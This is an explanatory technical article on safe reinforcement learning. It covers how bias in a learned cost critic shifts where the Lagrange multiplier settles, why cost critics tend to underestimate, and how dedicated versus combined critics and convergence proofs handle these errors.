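# Cost critic bias and the Lagrange multiplier in safe reinforcement learning

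## What is a cost critic, and where does its estimate enter training?

Safe reinforcement learning trains a system to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent receives when it does something its designers want to limit, such as moving too fast or entering a hazard zone.

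Designers can easily state a limit on harm, but if they instead subtract cost from reward at a fixed rate, they can't know beforehand how much harm that rate will lead to. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning, where the cost has its own limit, as the main formalism for research on safe exploration. They also released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated control tasks for measuring progress.

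### The constrained problem

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a reward function r, a cost function c, a discount factor gamma and a budget d. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the task as

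$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, and the two Q functions give the reward and the cost that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. For the cost,

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

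The sum inside the brackets is the discounted cost return, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by gamma to the power t. The reward version replaces c with r.

Papers differ on which states the outer average runs over. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) averages over the states in which episodes begin. Wu and colleagues average over the states that the policy visits, as does *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026). The difference matters when a program has to compute the average from stored data.

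The examples from here on use an episode of 1,000 steps, a cost of 0 or 1 on each step, a budget of 25 and a gamma of 0.99. A policy exactly on budget therefore incurs a cost on 2.5% of its steps. Liu and colleagues use this set-up on Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite of simulated robots. In its velocity tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step when it moves faster than a set threshold. In its navigation tasks, it incurs the same cost on each step inside a hazard.

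Li and colleagues set a budget of 5 for their velocity tasks, which allows one costly step in two hundred. A budget of 25 is still common, and the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) also counts a trained policy as safe when its undiscounted episode cost averages below 25 over 128 test episodes.

This kind of constraint limits only the average cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in three episodes and a cost of 100 in a fourth exactly meets a budget of 25. Some researchers object to this. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), for example, argue in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that averaging masks rare but catastrophic failures, and they constrain the worst part of the distribution instead. Most work on cost critics uses the plain average.

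### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Standard training methods maximise one quantity and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian method folds the condition into the objective by means of a non-negative weight, the Lagrange multiplier lambda:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\right]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right]-d\right)$$

With lambda held fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified reward, r minus lambda times c (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*). Lambda sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of cost. At lambda = 2 it should give up as much as two units of reward, and at lambda = 0 it ignores cost. If lambda is too low, the policy exceeds its cost limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up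 more reward than the constraint requires, which is called excess conservatism.

The right value of lambda depends on the task and on what the agent has learned so far, so the algorithm has to find it during training. It alternates between improving the policy at the current lambda and adjusting lambda with the dual update, which raises lambda when the estimated cost exceeds the budget and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero.

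CMDPs have a zero duality gap, meaning that the relaxed problem and the original one have the same optimal value, though Wu and colleagues state this result only "under certain assumptions". Girstl and colleagues infer from the zero gap that the method converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. In practice, the algorithm has finite data and must estimate the expected cost in the constraint.

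### The cost critic and its training target

A cost critic is a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates Q_c, the discounted cost return under the current policy. Some versions take only the state. Algorithms of this family also train a reward critic in much the same way.

A single network for the combined quantity, r minus lambda times c, would take less computation. But every large change in lambda changes the function that the network has to represent, and Girstl and colleagues describe the relearning as slow. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also keeps reward and cost in separate networks because lambda may change rapidly. With two critics, the algorithm can reweight their outputs at once, without retraining either.

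Nobody can hand the network the true discounted cost return to copy, since that would mean running the policy to the end of an episode from every state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets around this by letting the network learn from its own later predictions. After a step from state s to state s′, at cost c, the training target is

$$y=c+\gamma\,\hat{Q}_c^{-}(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

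and training reduces the squared difference between y and the critic's current output for (s, a). The hat marks a learned estimate, and a′ is an action that the current policy would take in s′. The minus sign marks the target network, a copy of the critic that trails slowly behind it so that the target does not shift with every training step. In the settings of Liu and colleagues the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update.

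Suppose the copy predicts 3.0 for the next state and action. If the current step incurred a cost of 1, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. If it incurred no cost, the target is 2.97. If the critic currently outputs 3.2 for this step, the update would raise its estimate in the first case and lower it in the second.

Only the c in the target is measured, and the rest is the network's own prediction of future cost. For an on-budget policy in the 1,000-step example, c is zero on 39 steps out of 40, so on those steps the target comes entirely from the critic's own prediction. Any error in the prediction for s′ then carries over to the prediction for s, and from there to earlier states. Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both list this reuse of predictions as a source of critic error, along with the network's limits as an approximator.

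The size of the critic's errors also depends on where its data come from. On-policy methods learn only from steps the current policy has just taken, then discard them. Off-policy methods store steps in a replay buffer and reuse each one many times. They need far less interaction with the environment, but the critic has to estimate the current policy's cost from steps that earlier versions of the policy took. Li and colleagues note that most existing safe reinforcement learning methods are on-policy.

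### The actor path

Training uses the critic's output in two places. One is the update of the policy, where the network that represents the policy goes by the name of actor. In the off-policy form that Liu and colleagues give, the actor minimises

$$J_{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\hat{Q}_r(s,\pi(s))+\lambda\,\hat{Q}_c(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

where D is a batch of states from the replay buffer. The computer obtains the direction of improvement by differentiating with respect to the action, which gives the slope of the reward critic minus lambda times the slope of the cost critic. The policy moves towards actions that the reward critic scores higher and the cost critic scores lower, and lambda sets how much each pull counts. A very large lambda would make the steps too large, so Stooke and colleagues divide the whole expression by 1 + lambda.

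On-policy methods usually achieve the same effect with a cost advantage, an estimate of how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's average behaviour in that state. They make actions with a high cost advantage less likely, again in proportion to lambda.

When lambda is zero, the cost term drops out of the actor update. The cost critic keeps training, but its output does not affect the policy until the dual update raises lambda again.

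### The dual update, in two forms

The other place is the dual update itself. It needs a number to compare with the budget, the dual signal, and designers have two obvious candidates. They can use the critic, averaging its predictions over a batch of B states from the replay buffer:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\hat{Q}_c(s_i,\pi(s_i))-d\right]\right)$$

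Or they can leave the critic out and average the measured costs C of the last N complete episodes:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}C_j-d\right]\right)$$

In both, η is a small step size, and the maximum with zero keeps lambda from going negative. If the last four episodes have costs of 40, 10, 35 and 31, their mean is 29, which exceeds the limit of 25 by 4, so lambda rises by 4η. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.00001 for their velocity tasks, so a steady excess of 5 would take twenty thousand updates to raise lambda by 1. Lambda is in effect a running total of past excesses and shortfalls, except when the floor at zero stops it from falling further.

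The multiplier loss that Liu and colleagues present as standard leads to the critic-driven form. Wu and colleagues also use a critic estimate in the update, though a deliberately high one. Girstl and colleagues use the simplest version of the measured form, with N = 1. After each episode, lambda changes by the step size times the difference between that episode's cost and the budget. Keswani and colleagues keep a sliding window of recent episode costs and update lambda with the average of the worst ones instead of the mean. They bypass the critic here because they want the penalty to reflect the safety that the agent has actually achieved, independent of errors in value estimation. But their actor learns from a cost critic, so critic errors can still affect training through the actor.

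Even with a perfect critic, the two formulas measure slightly different things. The critic's prediction discounts future costs, while the episode cost does not. The batch also contains states from all stages of an episode, many of them reached by older policies. In another part of their algorithm, Liu and colleagues compare a batch average of the critic with the average discounted cost of recent episodes, and they caution that the two involve different state distributions and remaining horizons.

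Off-policy training also makes it hard to update lambda from fresh data. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the tradeoff. If the algorithm updates after every environment step, it has only one fresh sample on which to base lambda. If it waits for a full batch of fresh samples, it learns less from each environment step. If it uses the whole replay buffer, it adjusts lambda to past policies instead of the current one.

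### Ranking against threshold

Reward critics also make errors, for many of the same reasons, yet reinforcement learning still works. Wu and colleagues explain why errors in cost estimates are a bigger problem. A reward estimate can be far from the true value and still improve the policy, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. The dual update, however, compares the cost estimate with a fixed threshold, so the estimate itself must be accurate.

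Suppose a robot can brake or accelerate, with no discounting, so that the critic's predictions and the budget are on the same scale. Braking has a true cost of 27 and accelerating 31, but the critic underestimates both by 5, predicting 22 and 26. This doesn't harm the actor update, because braking still has the lower predicted cost by 4, and an error that is the same for every action disappears when the critic is differentiated with respect to the action. If the policy then correctly brakes, its true cost of 27 is over the budget, so lambda should rise. But the critic's estimate of 22 is under the budget, so a dual update that uses it lowers lambda. Wu and colleagues make the same point in general terms: whenever the estimate and the true cost lie on opposite sides of the threshold, lambda moves in the wrong direction and becomes a misleading weight in the policy's objective.

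Real critic errors, however, are seldom the same for every action, and an uneven error can change the ranking of rewards or of costs, which harms the actor path as well. With two critics, correct rankings are also not quite enough, because the actor weighs one critic against the other. If the reward critic doubles every difference between actions, the actor gives cost half the weight it should. That error is correctable, because the policy will exceed the cost limit and the dual update will raise lambda until the balance is restored. This correction works only if the dual signal is sound. If the signal comes from a cost critic that is wrong about the level of cost, the algorithm has no other measurement to reveal the error.

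## What does a wrong cost estimate do to the multiplier?

The dual update keeps changing lambda as long as the dual signal differs from the budget. It does not correct errors in the signal, so training can settle where the signal equals the budget even if the true cost does not.

### Where lambda comes to rest

Let J be the true expected cost of the current policy. Suppose the dual signal is J + b, where b is a constant error, negative if the critic underestimates. While lambda is above zero, the dual update is

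$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(J+b-d)$$

Lambda stops moving when the bracket equals zero, which happens at

$$J=d-b$$

With a budget of 25 and an underestimate of 5 (b = −5), the policy settles at a true cost of 30, a lasting violation of 5. With an overestimate of 5, it settles at a true cost of 20, which is more conservative than necessary. More training doesn't help in either case, because the estimated cost already equals the budget and the multiplier stops changing.

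The same result follows from the dual function, which is the best value of the Lagrangian at each lambda. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the slope of this function as the cost of the best policy at that lambda minus the threshold d. Adding b to the cost is therefore equivalent to subtracting b from the threshold, so a dual update with this bias is a correct update for a problem with threshold d − b.

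So the agent in the example solves its task well, but for a budget of 30, and a looser budget allows more reward. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that the optimal multiplier limits how much reward the agent can gain from a looser constraint. If that multiplier is 2, five extra units of cost allow at most ten extra units of reward. Underestimating cost therefore tends to make the reward curve look better, and the fault is visible only if someone also plots the measured cost.

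The error can also be a factor rather than an offset. If the signal is κJ, lambda stops changing when κJ = d, so the cost at that point is d/κ. With d = 25, a factor of 0.8 gives a cost of 31.25, and a factor of 1.25 gives 20. One source of such a factor is comparing a critic's discounted cost predictions with an undiscounted budget.

### One update, worked through

If a policy has a true cost of 30, a critic estimate of 24, a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.05, lambda should rise by 0.05 × (30 − 25) = 0.25. The algorithm instead computes 0.05 × (24 − 25) and lowers lambda by 0.05. A lambda of 1 becomes 0.95 instead of 1.25, so the next actor update penalizes cost less even though the policy is already over budget. The true cost and the estimate then both rise until the estimate reaches 25.

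How far above the budget the true cost settles depends on the kind of error. If the critic estimates 24 when the true cost is 30, the error could be an offset of −6 or a factor of 0.8. At a budget of 25, the true cost would settle at 31 with the offset and 31.25 with the factor, so the difference hardly matters. At the budget of 5 that Li and colleagues use for their velocity tasks, it would settle at 11 with the offset, more than twice the limit, but at 6.25 with the factor. Predicting the violation at a new budget therefore requires comparing the critic with measured costs at more than one cost level.

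Experiments agree with the direction of this effect. Wu and colleagues compared the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, the Lagrangian version of the off-policy method soft actor-critic, with the average discounted cost return over 100 test episodes. On two example tasks, SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and satisfied the constraints poorly. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives large critic biases as the reason constraints are hard to satisfy with standard critics. It instead uses critics that predict 25 quantiles of the return and averages them. Neither paper tests the derivation's prediction that the violation equals the bias.

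### Lambda stuck at zero

Suppose a policy trained for reward alone has a true cost of 48, and the critic's estimates are half the true values. The estimate is 24, just under the budget of 25, so each dual update lowers lambda until it reaches its floor of zero. The agent is then doing ordinary reinforcement learning at almost twice its cost budget. Lambda rises again only if the estimate exceeds 25, either because the critic improves or because the policy's true cost increases.

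If the cost estimate is too low by a constant amount, lambda gets stuck in this way when that amount is at least as large as the reward-only policy's excess over the budget. The violation is then no larger than the underestimate, because nothing pushes the agent to incur more cost than the reward-only policy does.

If b is larger than the budget, say +30 against a budget of 25, the signal exceeds the budget even for a policy that never incurs cost. Lambda then rises without limit, or up to its cap if it has one, and the agent gives up almost any reward to avoid cost. A factor error cannot cause this if a zero-cost policy exists, because any factor times zero is zero.

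According to Wu and colleagues, the lambda that minimises the Lagrangian for a fixed policy is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the threshold, and zero if it does not.

### What the derivation assumes

The algebra assumes that training converges, that the constraint is active (lambda is positive at the resting point), and that the dual steps are small enough for the policy to adapt to each new lambda before the next update. If the constraint is inactive under both the true cost and the critic's estimates, lambda goes to zero and the critic's error does no harm.

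Convergence is the most doubtful of the three, because lambda and the policy often oscillate. But a weaker result holds without it. Let J_k be the true cost and b_k the error at the k-th update. Because the floor at zero can only push lambda up, adding together K dual updates gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}J_k\;\le\;d-\bar b+\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

where b̄ is the average of the errors. The two sides are equal if lambda never touches the floor. As long as lambda stays bounded, the last term shrinks as K grows, and the average cost over the run approaches d − b̄. The error may vary from update to update, since only its average counts. The result applies only to the average over all the policies of the run, and the final policy may be well above or below it.

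The last term can be large in a short run. With Liu and colleagues' step size of 0.00001, if lambda climbs from 0 to 1 over 20,000 updates, the term equals 5, so the average cost over those updates can be 5 above the budget even with a perfect critic. If the same climb is spread over a million updates, the term is 0.1. A violation is therefore weak evidence of critic bias early in training, and much stronger evidence if it persists after lambda has levelled off.

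Old data cause a temporary error of a different kind. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports preliminary experiments in which frequent multiplier updates, based on many samples from earlier policies, led to significant overshoot. While the policy is getting safer, the old samples overstate its current cost, so b is positive and lambda climbs too far. Once the policy stops changing, fresh samples replace the old ones and the error fades. Noise and delay in measured episode costs likewise affect lambda's path more than the value it settles at.

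### When only the actor's critic is wrong

So far the error has been in the dual signal, but the critic also steers the policy through the actor path, where the same error has quite different effects. *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, 2026), a master's thesis on tabular learners, separates the two roles. In the algorithm Cheng analyses, the cost estimate both scores actions and drives the multiplier. These roles coincide in the limit of infinite training but differ in finite time. Cheng kept the cost table for scoring actions and took the dual signal from a rolling buffer of sampled episode costs.

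Suppose the dual signal is accurate and only the actor's critic is wrong. A critic error that is constant, as in the earlier braking example, or that varies only with the state does not affect the off-policy gradient.

A factor error changes the size of the cost gradient. If the critic's estimates are κ times the true values, the actor follows

$$\nabla_a Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,\kappa\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a)$$

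so the weight that actually counts is λκ. The dual update, which has an accurate signal, keeps raising lambda until the true cost is on budget. At that point λκ equals the ideal multiplier λ*, and lambda itself equals λ*/κ. If the ideal value is 2 and the factor is 0.8, lambda settles at 2.5. The final policy is the same as it would be with a perfect critic, and only the logged value of lambda differs. For this reason the lambda values of two runs are not directly comparable unless their critics have the same scale.

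This absorption takes time: with an excess cost of 5 and a step size of 0.00001, raising lambda by the extra 0.5 takes another 10,000 updates. It also fails if lambda's cap is too low. With a cap of 2.2 and a factor of 0.8, the effective weight cannot exceed 1.76, so the cost stays above the budget. Zaccaria and colleagues set their cap to 2/(ξ(1 − γ)), where ξ is the margin, in discounted cost units, by which at least one policy stays under the threshold. The formula assumes that reward and cost per step lie between 0 and 1. A margin of 5 and a gamma of 0.99 give a cap of 40. Their proof relies on the cap being at least twice the ideal multiplier, which lets the dual update absorb any factor down to 0.5.

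An error that varies with the action is more serious. Suppose an agent at full speed has a cost of 45 and must reduce it by 20. It can do this by slowing down near hazards, which loses 10 units of reward, or by taking a long detour, which loses 30. Slowing down is better because it loses 0.5 units of reward per unit of cost reduction, compared with 1.5 for the detour.

Now suppose the critic estimates the detour's saving correctly but estimates that slowing down saves only 4 units of cost. By its estimates, slowing down loses 2.5 units of reward per unit of cost saved, while the detour loses only 1.5. As lambda rises from zero, the agent takes the detour once lambda passes 1.5. The true cost then falls to 25, which is exactly the budget, so lambda stops rising, but the policy earns 20 less reward than it could. The dual signal is accurate throughout, but it cannot reveal this loss because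 the final policy meets the budget.

The error can also have the wrong sign. If the critic assigns a lower cost to a manoeuvre that in fact raises cost, a higher lambda leads the agent to use the manoeuvre more. The true cost then rises and the dual update raises lambda again, so the loop increases violations instead of correcting them. An accurate dual signal does not prevent this, because it reflects the rise in true cost and so pushes lambda higher.

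Cheng's results show that repairing the dual signal does not fix problems like these. The revised learner passed a set of optimality and feasibility checks when it controlled one or two simulated taxis, but with three it stalled on every random seed. Cheng attributes the stall to the number of entries in the joint table of states and actions and to the variance of the total cost. The number of entries makes the cost table itself hard to learn, whichever dual signal is used.

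### When lambda changes the critic's target

Influence also runs the other way, from lambda to the critic. If an algorithm trains a single critic on reward minus lambda times cost, its target is

$$y=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\hat{Q}^{-}(s',a')$$

so the correct output, Q_r − λQ_c, moves with lambda. At a state and action with a discounted cost return of 4, a rise in lambda from 1 to 1.5 lowers the correct output by 2. The critic's output adjusts only gradually, as TD learning passes the change back from later states to earlier ones, and in the meantime the actor works with a penalty close to the old one. With one constraint, this amounts to a delay between the dual update and the policy's response.

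The problem is worse with several constraints, because a stale critic can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the multiplier for constraint 1 has just risen from 1 to 2, and the multiplier for constraint 2 has fallen from 2 to 1. One action saves three units of the first cost, and another saves two units of the second. The second action was worth more at the old multipliers (4 against 3), but the first is worth more at the new ones (6 against 2). An actor that learns from the stale critic still prefers the second action.

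Yang, Huang and Wang call this target drift in *Why Dedicated Critics* (ICML 2026). They compare a single critic for the combined penalty of all constraints with a dedicated critic for the reward and for each constraint. They prove that the movement of the multipliers biases the combined critic but not the dedicated ones. In their simulated power system with several constraints, the algorithm with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints and the one with a combined critic did not.

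Dedicated critics avoid the drift because lambda does not appear in their training targets. Lambda still affects them indirectly, because changing it changes the policy, and each critic has to make predictions for the new policy.

Huang, Yang and Wang tested the design again in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (October 2026). They trained a controller for shared batteries on two simulated electricity networks, with 33 and 69 connection points. The controller had to limit three costs: the size of voltage violations, their number, and the overload on power lines. One version had a critic for each cost, while an otherwise identical version had a single critic for the three costs combined.

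| Measure (mean per five minutes, 5 runs of 100 test episodes) | 33 points, one cost critic | 33 points, separate critics | 69 points, one cost critic | 69 points, separate critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of voltage violations (thousandths of nominal voltage, per point) | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Number of voltage violations (hundredths, per point) | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Line overload (thousandths of a per cent, per line) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.15 |

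Separate critics cut the size of voltage violations by 52% on the smaller network and 41% on the larger one, at a slightly lower operating cost. The improvement in line overload is within the spread between runs. Both versions used a separate critic for the reward. The results favor separate cost critics, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding target drift, because a single critic may estimate three unlike costs less accurately even with fixed multipliers.

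A combined critic can also work. In *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, Panda and Bhatnagar train one critic on the reward minus the weighted excess costs, and update the multiplier using a running average of observed costs. Their two new constrained algorithms met an average cost limit of 0.2 on three Safety-Gym tasks, over ten random seeds.

The analysis handles the drift by making lambda the slowest-changing quantity in the algorithm. The critic's step size shrinks with the step count n as (1 + n) to the power −ν, and the multiplier's as (1 + n) to the power −β, with β larger than ν. The bound on the critic's mean squared error after t steps contains a term that shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, like t to the power ν − β. With the best choice, ν = 0.5 and β = 1, this factor is 0.001 after a million steps. With ν = 0.5 and β = 0.75, it would be about 0.03. If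 lambda's step size followed the same schedule as the critic's, the term would not shrink. Practical algorithms often use a fixed step size for lambda, and then the drift fades only if the excess cost does. The theorem bounds the critic's error but not the constraint violation.

### Critic error in convergence proofs

Many convergence proofs assume that the critic has no lasting bias. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also uses Lagrange multipliers, lets the critics learn much faster than the policy and the multipliers, so that the analysis can treat them as having already converged. It then assumes that their estimates are correct on average, which makes b zero and puts the resting point on budget. Such a proof shows that the dual update is sound when the cost estimates are correct on average, but it does not cover a critic with a lasting bias.

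*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) keeps the critic's error in the analysis, defining one worst-case error for the reward and another for the cost. Each is the largest mean squared gap between the true values and those of a linear critic's solution, over all policies the actor can represent. This error comes from the critic's form, so more data for the same critic does not reduce it.

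The clearest statement of how such errors reach the constraint comes from Zaccaria and colleagues. They study agents that see only part of the state and act on a window of recent observations and actions. They assume that, for every policy and every lambda the algorithm reaches, some procedure estimates two things: the value of each action for reward minus lambda times cost, and the policy's total discounted cost. The expected absolute error of each estimate is at most δ_est. The policy uses the first estimate and the dual update the second. After K iterations, the average violation is at most of the order of

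$$\left[d'-d+\delta(l)\right]_+ +\delta_{\text{est}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{K}}$$

Here d′ is the algorithm's working budget, δ(l) is the error from remembering only the last l steps, |A| is the number of actions, and the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. The last term becomes ten times smaller when the number of iterations K is a hundred times larger. The estimation error does not depend on K, so longer training does not reduce it, and the bound grows in proportion to it. This bound is the counterpart of the equality J = d − b.

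Tracing δ_est through their proof shows that the error in the dual signal adds 2δ_est to the bound and the error in the action values adds 2ξδ_est, where ξ is again the margin by which some policy can stay under the working budget. With a margin of 5, the error in the action values adds five times as much as the error in the dual signal. The earlier result showed that an accurate dual signal keeps the policy on budget, but action-value error still matters here because lambda is capped. A bad enough error in the action values may require a lambda above the cap, and a worst-case bound has to allow for that.

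The guarantee covers only the average over all iterations, so a policy with a cost of 45 can offset one with a cost of 5. It also applies only to agents that store their policy in a table, not in a neural network. Zaccaria and colleagues assume an error of at most δ_est at every lambda, so they don't address whether a real critic could keep up with a moving multiplier. Their main experiment, on a grid of 49 cells, uses exact values instead of estimates, so it tests the effect of memory length but not of δ_est. An appendix repeats the experiment with TD learning.

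The optimisation part of the proof builds on work by Ding and colleagues on natural policy gradient primal-dual methods, which adjust the policy with a rescaled gradient while updating lambda. They gave finite-time bounds for such a method in 2020 and a longer analysis in 2025, and Zaccaria and colleagues match their rate of one over the square root of K. Xu, Liang and Lan's CRPO (2021) has no multiplier. At each step it improves the reward if the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and otherwise reduces the cost. It is still sensitive to bias, because an estimate that is 5 too low delays the switch to cost reduction until the true cost is 5 above that threshold.

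If designers know a bound on the error, they can tighten or loosen the working budget to allow for it. Zaccaria and colleagues tighten it to d′ = d − δ(l), which ensures that any policy within the working budget also meets the real one, though a lower d′ weakens their guarantee on reward. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) includes a condition that loosens the working threshold by at least the estimation error, so that an unlucky estimate does not rule out the true best policy. For the critic that underestimates cost by 5, a working budget of 20 would bring the true cost back to 25, but only while the error stays at 5.

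## Why do cost critics tend to underestimate?

Researchers who compared cost critics' predictions with measured costs mostly found the predictions too low, which loosens the constraint. Purely random errors would tighten it about as often as they loosened it. The usual explanation is minimisation bias. The policy favours actions with a low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic has underestimated.

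### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose ten actions in some state all have a true cost of 3, and the critic's estimate of each has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten tends to be too low. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate is on average 0.56 below the true cost with two actions, 1.03 below with four and 1.54 below with ten. When an agent picks the action with the lowest of the ten estimates, the critic therefore predicts a cost of about 1.46 on average, while the true cost is 3. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 would reduce the bias with ten actions from 1.54 to 0.31.

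Wu and colleagues credit this result to Thrun and Schwartz, whose 1993 paper is better known for the opposite case. Q-learning, a method that values each state by its best available action, takes the highest of several noisy reward estimates and so overestimates reward. With costs the inequality is reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\min_{\pi}\hat{Q}_c(s,\pi(s))\right]\le\min_{\pi}Q_c(s,\pi(s))$$

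where the estimate is the true cost plus a noise term ε that averages zero.

The bias is smaller when the actions differ in true cost. With two actions that cost 3 and 4, the lower estimate averages 2.80, only 0.20 below the cost of the better action. But the agent picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the average true cost of its choice is 3.24, which is 0.44 above the estimate. The 0.44 gap is the relevant one for the dual update, because lambda should respond to the true cost of the actions the policy takes.

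A robot's policy doesn't choose from a list of actions. It is a network that shifts gradually towards actions with lower estimated cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, cover this case with an argument borrowed from TD3, an off-policy method that Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2018. Take one policy and update it in two ways, by a small step in each case. One update follows the learned critic and produces π̂. The other follows the true cost and produces π. Then, averaging over states,

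$$\hat{Q}_c(\hat{\pi})\le\hat{Q}_c(\pi)\le Q_c(\pi)\le Q_c(\hat{\pi})$$

The left inequality holds because π̂ is the policy that lowers the learned estimate most, and the right one because π lowers the true cost most. The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic doesn't already overestimate the cost of π. The three inequalities together imply that the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy the agent ends up with. So the argument shows that policy updates push the critic's error downwards, but not that the error is negative, since a critic that starts far too high can stay too high.

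Some algorithms put the minimum into the training target. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) defines the target for its Lagrangian baselines as the current cost plus the discounted lowest estimate over all next actions, and Gao and colleagues use the same form to introduce the problem. Such a critic would underestimate the current policy's cost even without noise, because it estimates the cost of the safest possible continuation. For example, a policy that uses its whole cost budget of 25 may be in a state from which it could avoid all further cost. A perfect critic of this kind would output zero there, and a dual update based on it would lower lambda. Wu and colleagues instead average over the current policy's next actions, so in their algorithm the minimisation works only through the actor.

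### How the error spreads

Because TD learning carries errors back to earlier states, a small bias at each state can add up to a large one. Let e be the amount by which selection lowers the estimate at each state, a negative number, and let b be the critic's average error. With a discount of gamma per step, the error settles where

$$b=\gamma\,(b+e),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{\gamma\,e}{1-\gamma}$$

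At a gamma of 0.99, b is 99 times e. A policy that exactly meets a budget of 25 has an average cost of 0.025 per step, so its discounted cost return in mid-episode is about 2.5. If selection lowers each estimate by 0.01, the critic's prediction drops by 0.99, to about 1.5. The error grows with distance from the end of the task, from 0.09 at ten steps before a final state to 0.63 at a hundred steps and 0.98 at five hundred.

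Overestimates of cost spread less than underestimates. Gao and colleagues point out, following the TD3 paper, that the policy tends to avoid actions with high cost estimates, so those estimates seldom enter a target. But when an underestimate leads the agent to take an action, the agent incurs the real cost and the critic trains on it, whereas an overestimate keeps the agent away from the action and may never get corrected. Underestimation by this route therefore persists only if new underestimates appear about as fast as fresh data removes the old ones.

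Replayed data makes the errors larger. The target for a stored step needs an estimate for the action that the current policy would take in the next state, and the buffer may contain no similar action in that state. The network then has to extrapolate, which adds noise, and the minimisation bias grows in proportion to the noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger bias in off-policy methods to this mismatch between stored data and the current policy.

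More training on the same data does not seem to help. On a one-legged running robot and a navigation task with buttons, Wu and colleagues raised the number of updates per environment step to 10 and 20 for competing off-policy methods. Rewards improved, but constraint satisfaction did not. They measured constraint violations, not the critic's error, so this is only indirect evidence about the bias.

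### The measurements

Researchers measure a critic's bias by pausing training, running the current policy for many episodes, and subtracting the average discounted cost return from the critic's prediction. More episodes make the estimate more precise. If the return has a standard deviation of 3 across episodes, the standard error of the average is 0.3 with 100 episodes and 0.09 with 1,000.

Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation in the SAC-Lag test described earlier, using 100 episodes per measurement. They repeated the measurement during training but show the error only as a curve, without giving numerical values. They report using six random seeds for their main comparisons but don't say how many they used for this test.

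In such curves, as with the dual signal, the average prediction over states from the whole episode can differ from the measured return, which counts cost from the first step, even if the critic is perfect. A robot that starts at rest and away from hazards usually has a lower expected cost at the start than later on, so the mismatch would make the critic's predictions look too high, which could hide underestimation but would not make it appear where there is none.

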